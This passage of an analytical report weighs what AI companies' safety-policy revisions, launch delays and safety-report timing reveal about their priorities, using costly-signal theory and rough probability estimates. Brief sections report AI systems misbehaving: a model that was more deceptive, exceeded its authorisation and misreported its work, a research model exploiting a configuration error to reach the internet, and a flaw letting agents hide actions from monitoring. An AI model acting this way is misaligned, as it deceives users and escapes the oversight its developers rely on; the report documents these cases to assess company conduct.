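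Knowing the outcome also changes how people read earlier events. The committee's staff found that 6 January was not a major target for protesters until Trump called his supporters to Washington on 19 December. Facebook had relaxed its measures in early December and removed the limit on group invitations three days before Trump's call. It can't fairly be criticised for failing to prepare for 6 January, even if its decision looks like such a failure today, but it can be for ignoring the wider movement, about which its own staff had warned.

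The people who raised the alarm often expected a different problem from the one that occurred. In September 2020, Facebook employees feared that a fast-growing group would flood users with false claims before the vote, but the worst of it came afterwards. On 3 December, company leaders discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections in place for the election in Georgia. The request now seems prescient, although its stated concern was that election rather than an attack on Congress.

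An observer can avoid some of this distortion by choosing cases based on what companies did, before learning the outcomes. Heron and Lie's work on stock options was persuasive because they started with tens of thousands of grants, most of them honest, rather than with the companies regulators had caught. For safety measures, the equivalent would be a list of every platform that relaxed its election rules in December 2020, or every self-driving company that went from two operators per car to one, including those nobody investigated.

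## Changes to usage policies and safety frameworks at AI companies

Courts and inquiries have made public few of the internal documents behind AI companies' policy changes. Outsiders therefore have to judge most changes by the difference between the old and new wording, the company's explanation and what the company does next.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" and weapons development as separate items among prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm. The rewritten policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. An army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork or cybersecurity.

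The news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later, and critics suspected that OpenAI was preparing to sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI first said it had wanted simple rules that were easy to apply. On 16 January Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, added that the company was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the blanket ban had made people think such work was forbidden. DARPA had announced that project in August 2023, so OpenAI's work with the military came before the policy change that seemed to be its first step.

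OpenAI probably changed its policy on 10 January because it opened the GPT Store that day. Users share customised versions of ChatGPT in the store, and the new policy included rules for the people who build them. Makanju's account, not the store's opening, explains why the company also dropped the military ban.

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work on drone defences with Anduril, a weapons maker, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Both deals fit the critics' suspicion, but OpenAI's competitors were also moving into defence work. Meta opened its models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI might well have made the same deals if it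 had planned nothing in January 2024 and had followed the market. The deals show that it came to want defence work, but they are weaker evidence of what it wanted when it edited the policy that January.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, so many Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage and target weapons, that the company declined to renew the contract and promised not to use AI in weaponry, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The promise was part of a list of applications that Google would not pursue, which also included surveillance that violated international norms.

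On 4 February 2025 Google removed the entire list of applications that its AI Principles had ruled out, including weapons. It promised human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights instead. These commitments do not necessarily rule out a weapon that complies with the laws of war, which the list had prohibited.

An observer could have linked the timing of the change to several nearby events. Donald Trump had taken office 15 days earlier, Google's parent company reported its earnings the same day, and an international AI summit opened in Paris six days later. The most ordinary explanation for the date is that Google also published its annual report on responsible AI on 4 February.

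The date of Google's change matters little here, because Google's explanation was close to what its critics suspected. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The contracts of up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025 fit that explanation, as does the later Pentagon deal that angered some of Google's employees. People still dispute whether Google acted because it believed democracies should lead in AI or because it didn't want to lose business to competitors that had already dropped such limits. Deleting its list of limits doesn't settle the question, since either motive would have led Google to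 do it.

### OpenAI's clause about riskier competitors

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In the new version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

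OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before it changed its framework, and launched o3 and o4-mini the day after. It judged that o3 and o4-mini fell below its "high" threshold in every category it tracked, so they did not need the safeguards that the new clause would have let it relax. This weakens the inference, suggested by the timing, that OpenAI changed the framework to excuse that week's launches. When it first treated a model as high-risk in biology, in July 2025, it applied the safeguards. In the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it defended its reading of the framework's wording rather than pointing to a competitor.

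OpenAI's clause was also less unusual than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original 2023 proposal for such frameworks, which recommended an escape clause in case less careful developers raced ahead. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar provision. Google added one to its revised safety framework on the day it dropped its weapons pledge, writing that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If both careful and careless companies write such clauses, we can infer little from OpenAI's clause about how careful it is.

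METR's conditions were that a company first try every other way of reducing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI promised only to acknowledge the adjustment, and planned to make it only if it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It could therefore relax its safeguards without saying that its models had become dangerous.

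### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards the company had never applied before. ASL-3 is for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned.

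Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed that standard. The old wording excluded theft by company insiders only if they were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider working for a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argued that the main danger from ASL-3 models comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights, so protecting against them would barely change the risk.

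The date of the change looks suspicious because that argument would have been just as good a year earlier, but it doesn't help show whether Anthropic found a requirement pointless or found that it couldn't meet it. Anthropic revised the framework twice between 15 October 2024 and the launch. If it had picked both dates at random, there would have been only a 7% chance that either fell in the last eight days before the launch. But revisions are not expected to fall at random, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time has to read it closely, and may discover either problem shortly before the launch.

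In an account published nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that staff had understood the security goal in different ways. Some believed the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as a lower goal that did not include stopping sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that one. If the stricter reading was right, Anthropic changed the rule instead of delaying Claude Opus 4, which would be a real conflict between speed and safety. If the lower reading was right, the change only put the rule's original meaning in writing.

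In the previous revision, on 31 March, 52 days before the launch, Anthropic also dropped a commitment that would soon have applied. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It again gave a reason, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic therefore relaxed two rules in two months, both of which the next model would have triggered. The two changes together are better evidence than either alone, though the same preparations for ASL-3 probably led to both.

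### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 split that commitment into safeguards the company planned to adopt whatever others did and stronger ones it thought the whole industry would need to keep the risk low. Anthropic wrote of the stronger safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

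Anthropic still promised to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will match those measures before going ahead. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and at least one is careless, which is roughly how Karnofsky described the industry.

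The company must now also publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model of the kind just described and the company has removed important details from the public version. Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that an Anthropic spokesperson called the policy the company's strongest yet on public accountability.

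Many readers connected the change to Hegseth's ultimatum. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the company had chosen the day the ultimatum became news to drop its main promise. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reported that the company had told the Wall Street Journal there was no link, but added that it was "hard not to read the change in that light".

### When Anthropic decided

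Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the framework, and wrote that he first pushed for the new version that February. The Pentagon contract that Hegseth threatened to cancel did not exist until July 2025. If Karnofsky's date is right, the idea cannot have started as a concession in a dispute over that contract.

He is an interested witness, and he published his account on the day of the change, when the company most needed a good explanation. However, other traces of earlier work support him:

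- People outside the drafting group had seen the new framework before its release. Karnofsky answers questions that he says he received as private feedback on previews.
- Anthropic published its first risk report and its first roadmap along with the framework. Each needed contributions from several teams.
- One roadmap goal, on finding ways round the company's own safeguards, carries the date 19 February 2026 in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is five days before the ultimatum.
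- During February the company gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of the framework, already aligned with version 3.0, and posted it publicly on 24 March.

The roadmap date shows that Anthropic did not write the text in response to the ultimatum. The company may still have been responding to earlier pressure, since its quarrel with the Pentagon was several weeks old by then. None of this evidence shows when Anthropic chose to publish on Tuesday 24 February. It could have had a finished text and brought publication forward, or declined to postpone it.

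Karnofsky wrote that the company had not waited longer because the old rules were distorting its work every day, and that he wished the change had come much sooner. He also thought that a change at the last possible moment would look worse, and that this moment "could be relatively soon".

On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote its safety framework, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The company's closeness to that threshold is a more promising explanation for the framework change than a dispute over military contracts.

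### Yielding to the Pentagon or to competition

Critics who said that Anthropic had "given in" could mean that it relaxed its framework to placate the Pentagon, or that it did so because it did not want to stop while competitors carried on. Both explanations fit the date of the change, but they lead to different expectations about almost everything else.

| Fact | If Anthropic yielded to the Pentagon | If Anthropic yielded to competition |
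|---|---|---|
| Publication on the day of the ultimatum | Somewhat more likely | A coincidence |
| Work on the revision from February 2025 | Hard to explain, except as a text the company already had to hand | Expected |
| No change to the limits on military use | Surprising, since these were what the Pentagon wanted removed | Expected |
| Promises to delay that depend on what competitors do | No reason to expect them | Expected |
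| Refusal of the demand on 26 February | Surprising | No bearing |
| Complaint about an anti-regulatory political climate | Fits loosely | Fits, since without regulation competitors need not stop either |

A rough calculation shows how much the release date can change a reader's estimate. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% chance that Anthropic yielded to the Pentagon and a 70% chance that it yielded to competition. If the company had planned to publish in the second half of February, which had ten weekdays, an unrelated release had about a 10% chance of falling on the day of the ultimatum. Suppose that chance was 30% if the company was trying to placate the Pentagon. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the reader's estimate for the Pentagon to 56%.

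Anthropic also left its military limits unchanged. If that had a 20% chance under the Pentagon explanation and an 80% chance under the other, the probability of the Pentagon explanation falls to 24%. Applying the same percentages to the company's refusal two days later would lower it to 7%. But a company that plans to refuse a demand will leave its limits in place, so the two facts are not independent evidence, and the right figure is between 7% and 24%. These percentages are guesses, but the date would have to be much stronger evidence than assumed here to outweigh the content of the policy change.

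Anthropic refused publicly and lost its contract as a result. The refusal also led to the supply chain risk designation, which Anthropic challenged in a lawsuit on 9 March. According to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), a judge in California blocked the designation on 26 March, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend it while a parallel case continued.

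Two details slightly weaken the refusal as a signal. *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company said it was not walking away from negotiations, and by 4 March the Financial Times was reporting new talks. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Even so, a company that had just weakened its framework to please the Pentagon would hardly have accepted the designation rather than give the Pentagon what it had actually asked for.

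Competition explains the change better than military pressure does. Anthropic more or less gave this explanation in the new framework, where it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw no sign of military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, although he attributed the change to the company's confidence in its product.

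But "competition" could refer to either of two motives. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its market position, or it may have believed that pausing alone would make nobody safer. Karnofsky gave the second reason, but he put another first, which was that the old framework had design flaws. For example, it put pressure on staff to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. An outsider can't check that, but the argument about design flaws has some force whether or not it was the real motive, because people tend to answer less honestly when a rule penalizes honest answers.

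### What people had taken the old promise to mean

The sharpest criticism was about Anthropic changing its commitment at all, more than about when it did so. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs that forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the framework.

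Karnofsky replied that the framework had always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. He agreed that it had been easy to get a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that. He denied that the company could revise the framework at will, since this revision had taken a year of effort. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

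This disagreement also affects how outsiders should interpret the framework's earlier history. If the promise to pause was binding, adopting it in 2023 was a credible signal of Anthropic's priorities, and dropping it in February 2026 was a large change of direction. If Anthropic could always drop the promise once it became burdensome, the original signal was weaker than people had supposed, and the February change revealed more about the company's original priorities than about a shift in them. Critics therefore can't consistently say both that the promise was never worth anything and that abandoning it shows a company transformed.

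Commenters also pointed to financial incentives. One noted that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain a great deal if Anthropic went public, which it was preparing to do by the autumn. They had this incentive throughout 2025 and 2026, so it can help explain the direction of the change but not its timing.

### What happened to the threshold

Anthropic's old promise would have been tested within the year. One of the highest thresholds in the old framework was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could meet the corresponding security requirements only by pausing or coming close to it. The nearest equivalent in the new framework is a model that doubles the pace of progress.

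In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the safety report for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated 9 November and stated that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety report concerned one model and the investor filing concerned the company's expected rate of progress.

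These events favour the competition explanation. Anthropic removed a rule shortly before it would have become very burdensome to follow, roughly as Karnofsky had predicted. The events don't show which competitive motive Anthropic had, because a company determined to keep its lead and a company that sincerely thought pausing alone was useless would both have dropped the rule.

Anthropic's behavior when no rule forces it to slow down is a better test. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up. Holding back finished products costs revenue, so the pause is evidence against the view that the company dropped its promise simply to sell faster.

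It is also a much smaller step than Anthropic once promised. The old commitment covered training as well as release, and a company that keeps its best models to itself can still use them to build better ones. Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still considered stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. Much will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether it continues if a competitor releases a better model.

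### A change that followed a legal date

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a simpler case. It is meant to satisfy California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic published it 13 days earlier, on 19 December 2025. The law's effective date is enough to explain the timing, without a contract, a launch or a political dispute.

The legal date does not explain why Anthropic wrote a second document rather than relying on the framework it already had. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the main framework focused on the catastrophic risks it considered most important, without expanding it to cover every legal obligation. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the second document a weaker alternative and objected that it had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei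 replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Flexibility is a fair description of the effect, because a company that has met its legal duties in one document can rewrite the other with less legal risk. Anthropic rewrote the other document in February, 67 days after the December one. The December document may have been preparation for that rewrite, which would be further evidence that the company had planned the rewrite before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. But a company with no such plan might also have wanted to keep its legal promises short, so the sequence only slightly favours this reading.

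### Changes that no policy page announces

All these cases began with someone comparing two published texts. A company can also change what its models will do without changing the published text. AI Watchman, a system built by Dai and colleagues, tracks refusals to detect such changes. It draws its requests from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues.

A record of how models answer over time adds a date that companies don't control. Suppose a company loosens its published rule on a subject in June, but its models began answering questions about that subject in March. The company must then have made the decision by March, so an event in May cannot have caused it.

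Small samples are a problem here too, with only about seven pages for each issue. If a model refused one request in ten purely at random, it would refuse three or more out of seven about 2.6% of the time, so around 11 of the 421 issues would show such a cluster in every round of testing. A change is convincing only if it persists over several rounds or affects many related issues at once.

Refusals can also change form. Dai and colleagues were particularly concerned about "safe completions", in which a model gives a partial or harmless answer instead of openly declining. Retraining a model to do this will reduce open refusals, so an observer might conclude that the company had loosened its rules even though users were getting no more information than before. A real change in behaviour may also be an unintended side effect of retraining.

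The method works only on models that outsiders can question. Amodei has written that Anthropic supplies custom models to national security customers, and the public has no access to them. For the uses central to the disputes over military policy, outsiders still depend on published rules, contracts and what the companies choose to tell them.

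## Release dates, delays and late safety reports

A delayed launch can be much better evidence of a company's priorities than a change to its usage policy, as long as the company could have launched and chose not to. The company loses sales every week it holds back a finished model, whereas rewriting a policy costs it almost nothing.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the theory of costly signals to AI to help policymakers judge whether governments and companies meant what they said about it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, published the paper. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

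They used four mechanisms from research on international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) derived these from whether the sender incurs a cost at the time of the signal or later, and whether the size of that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
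| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can earn the cost back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

In Quek's experiments, tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results describe what persuades an audience, whether or not the message is true.

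A delayed launch is mainly an instalment cost, because the company loses revenue for as long as it waits. Quek noted that senders can stop paying some instalments, which creates a commitment problem. Delays have this problem because a company can release its model at any time. Announcing a delay therefore costs the company little, and the evidence that it prioritises safety grows with each week it waits.

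CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may judge costs differently than governments do. For example, a company without enough computers to serve a new model loses little by postponing it.

### Claude, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two attempts by AI companies to show that they took safety seriously. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card describing the model's risks. They thought the card failed as a signal because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had set off a rush among OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. They considered this a successful signal, with Anthropic accepting lost revenue as an instalment cost to avoid encouraging "frantic corner-cutting".

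The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. As reported, Altman complained about the harm the comparison could do, without saying whether it was correct.

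The dates only partly support the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it. Both companies launched these models on 14 March 2023. Both had waited, but OpenAI differed in having released ChatGPT in November 2022, when no competitor had a similar product on the market.

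Restraint is a good explanation for why Anthropic didn't release Claude before ChatGPT came out, but a weaker one for the 104 days between ChatGPT's release and Claude's. The rush to release chatbots had already begun, and withholding Claude could no longer prevent it. Anthropic may still have been turning a research model into a product. It may also have been short of computing power, since it announced a cloud partnership with Google only in February 2023, less than six weeks before Claude's launch.

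These explanations make different predictions. If the product is unready, the company should launch once it has fixed the faults, whatever its competitors do. If computing power is scarce, the company should launch after it gets more, and early customers should face waiting lists or usage limits. If the company is holding back to avoid a race, it should wait for a competitor to launch first, and do the same with later models.

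Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, but it did not keep holding back its models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as being at the frontier. The delay of Claude was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do two years later. Its motive in 2022 may still have been sincere, because a company can change its mind once competitors are well ahead.

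### An open model that OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI's delay in July 2025 is easier to interpret, because the company had already said when it would launch. It was about to release an open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Altman said the launch had been set for the following week but the team needed more time to test "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw an open model after releasing it.

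A competing explanation immediately emerged that OpenAI wanted time to improve its open model because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a strong one, Kimi K2. Either motive would have produced the same delay of about three weeks.

On 5 August, OpenAI released the model along with a study in which its researchers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. This makes the safety explanation more plausible, because a company that was only improving its product would not have needed such a study. However, OpenAI could have begun the work before July, so the study confirms that the tests took place but doesn't prove that they caused the delay.

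### OpenAI's delays and training pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI slowed one model, cancelled another and paused training at least twice. Outsiders learned of some of these decisions only afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed the development of its Astra model | The same day |
| July to August | Paused some training for two weeks | 18 August |
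| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | The same day |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models | Within days |
| 28 September | Called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same day |
| 1 October | Resumed training | 23 October |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | The same day |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for the August measures, the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the pause.

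People outside OpenAI cannot tell how long these measures delayed Astra, because they have no earlier public release date to measure from. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing the slowdown, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the release date was unclear even before the announcement.

The resources OpenAI gave up are a little clearer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that use continues for as long as the system runs. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing costs of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI continued work on customer products throughout, so it gave up research time and computing power but kept its existing sales.

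At first, the August measures made OpenAI look more cautious than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's statement that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed certain safeguards. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. That pause had probably begun before Axios made its comparison, so at least part of the apparent contrast came from when each company disclosed its pause.

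### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release it, and OpenAI confirmed the report. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its actions to users.

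NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay, whereas Stanciuc described a cancellation. "Cancellation" fits better, because OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer and then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Customers who had expected a new Astra model in October therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer, depending on OpenAI's planned release date.

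A shortage of computing power is an unlikely reason for the cancellation. OpenAI promised more than 20 launches at its developer conference the next day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions that the company did release two smaller models from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

Ordinary quality control is harder to rule out. A coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both unsafe and a bad product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Even a company that put speed first might therefore have skipped this model, particularly after a summer of incidents and with a share offering in preparation.

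A rough example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that OpenAI puts speed first. Suppose also that a company that puts speed first would cancel such a model 30% of the time, because releasing it would damage its product and reputation, and that any other company would cancel it 80% of the time. The cancellation then lowers the reader's estimate from 30% to 14%. If the fault had been one that ordinary customers would never notice, such as a weakness in the model's refusals to help with biological weapons, a company that puts speed first might have cancelled only 5% of the time. The same cancellation would then lower the estimate from 30% to 3%.

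OpenAI may have announced the delay on 28 September because its developer conference was approaching, or because AI executives were due at the White House the next day. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026), the developer Manton Reece noticed that the Journal's article quoted OpenAI staff, and presumed that the company had arranged the article to lower expectations before the conference. That is plausible, but OpenAI would want to warn developers before the conference whatever its reason for withholding the model. Neither event shows when or why OpenAI decided to withhold it.

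### A pause that ended before the news did

The late-September training pause had a different cause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in the week before the cancellation and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This commitment constrains the company only weakly, because OpenAI itself decides when it is confident.

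Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted between four and 11 days. OpenAI disclosed the resumption 22 days later, on 23 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) and Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), published on 4 and 5 October, both described training as paused. Someone who assumed the pause ended on the disclosure date would think it had lasted 26 to 33 days and would greatly overestimate what OpenAI had given up.

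There is good evidence that OpenAI used the time for security work. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. OpenAI could not easily have faked a flaw in another organisation's software. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

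### Counting the days to a safety report

When a company launches a model, outsiders can count the days between the launch and the model's safety report, which is simpler than measuring a launch delay.

report lag = date of safety report − date of launch

A lag of zero means that the company published the report with the model. Measuring the lag does not require a coincidence window, as linking a launch to a policy change does, because the report and the launch concern the same model. The company also controls both dates. If the report is unfinished on launch day, the company must either delay the launch or release the model without the report, and its choice is direct evidence of how it ranks openness about safety against speed.

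A late report is weaker evidence about safety itself, since a company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. It said that it had tested the model's safety before release, that the release was "experimental", and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Fortune (2025) reported that an expert on AI governance had called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

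The lag should be counted from the first day of public access, because the dangers a safety report describes begin when people can use a model, whatever the company calls the release. People had been able to use this model since March. If the lag is counted from general availability on 17 June, as Google's explanation implies, the card was two months early.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would get no system card because it was not a "frontier" model. Two days later it released the more capable o3 and o4-mini with a system card, which is consistent with that explanation. Both Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, so the dispute was partly about who decides which models are significant.

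A missing report should be counted as later than any published one. Suppose a company launches five models and publishes reports on four of them after 0, 0, 7 and 22 days, but never publishes the fifth. The median lag is 3.5 days if the missing report is left out and seven days if it is counted as the longest. Leaving it out would therefore make the company look faster because it failed to publish. The share of launches with a report by a fixed day is a clearer measure still: 40% on launch day, 60% within a week and 80% within a month.

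### Reports that arrive on time

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and its safety report together in February 2026. The report exposed the dispute over the model's safeguards. Gallagher notes that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity, and that the disputed safeguards were meant to protect against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

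OpenAI argued that these safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. But it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability, which weakens its defence. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler rejected the company's claim that the wording was ambiguous. No independent body existed to settle the question before the launch.

A company can release a safety report on the same day as its model, a report lag of zero, despite a serious disagreement about safety, and a company with a longer lag may have tested more thoroughly. A company can also easily avoid a lag by publishing a thin report. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Because SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model, a company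 with no interest in safety would also publish one promptly.

Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on difficult problems, raised the question of which report belonged to which model. The new version, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

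The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model.

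If that is right, the report lag was seven days. If Deep Think ran on the older model, that model's card already existed and only the new evaluations could have lagged. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later supports Gallagher's inference. The high score is weaker evidence, because more thinking time can also improve results without a new model. But Google's promise was about performance, so the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% called for new evaluations either way. Google said it had done some, but outsiders could not check them.

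| Release | Report lag | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
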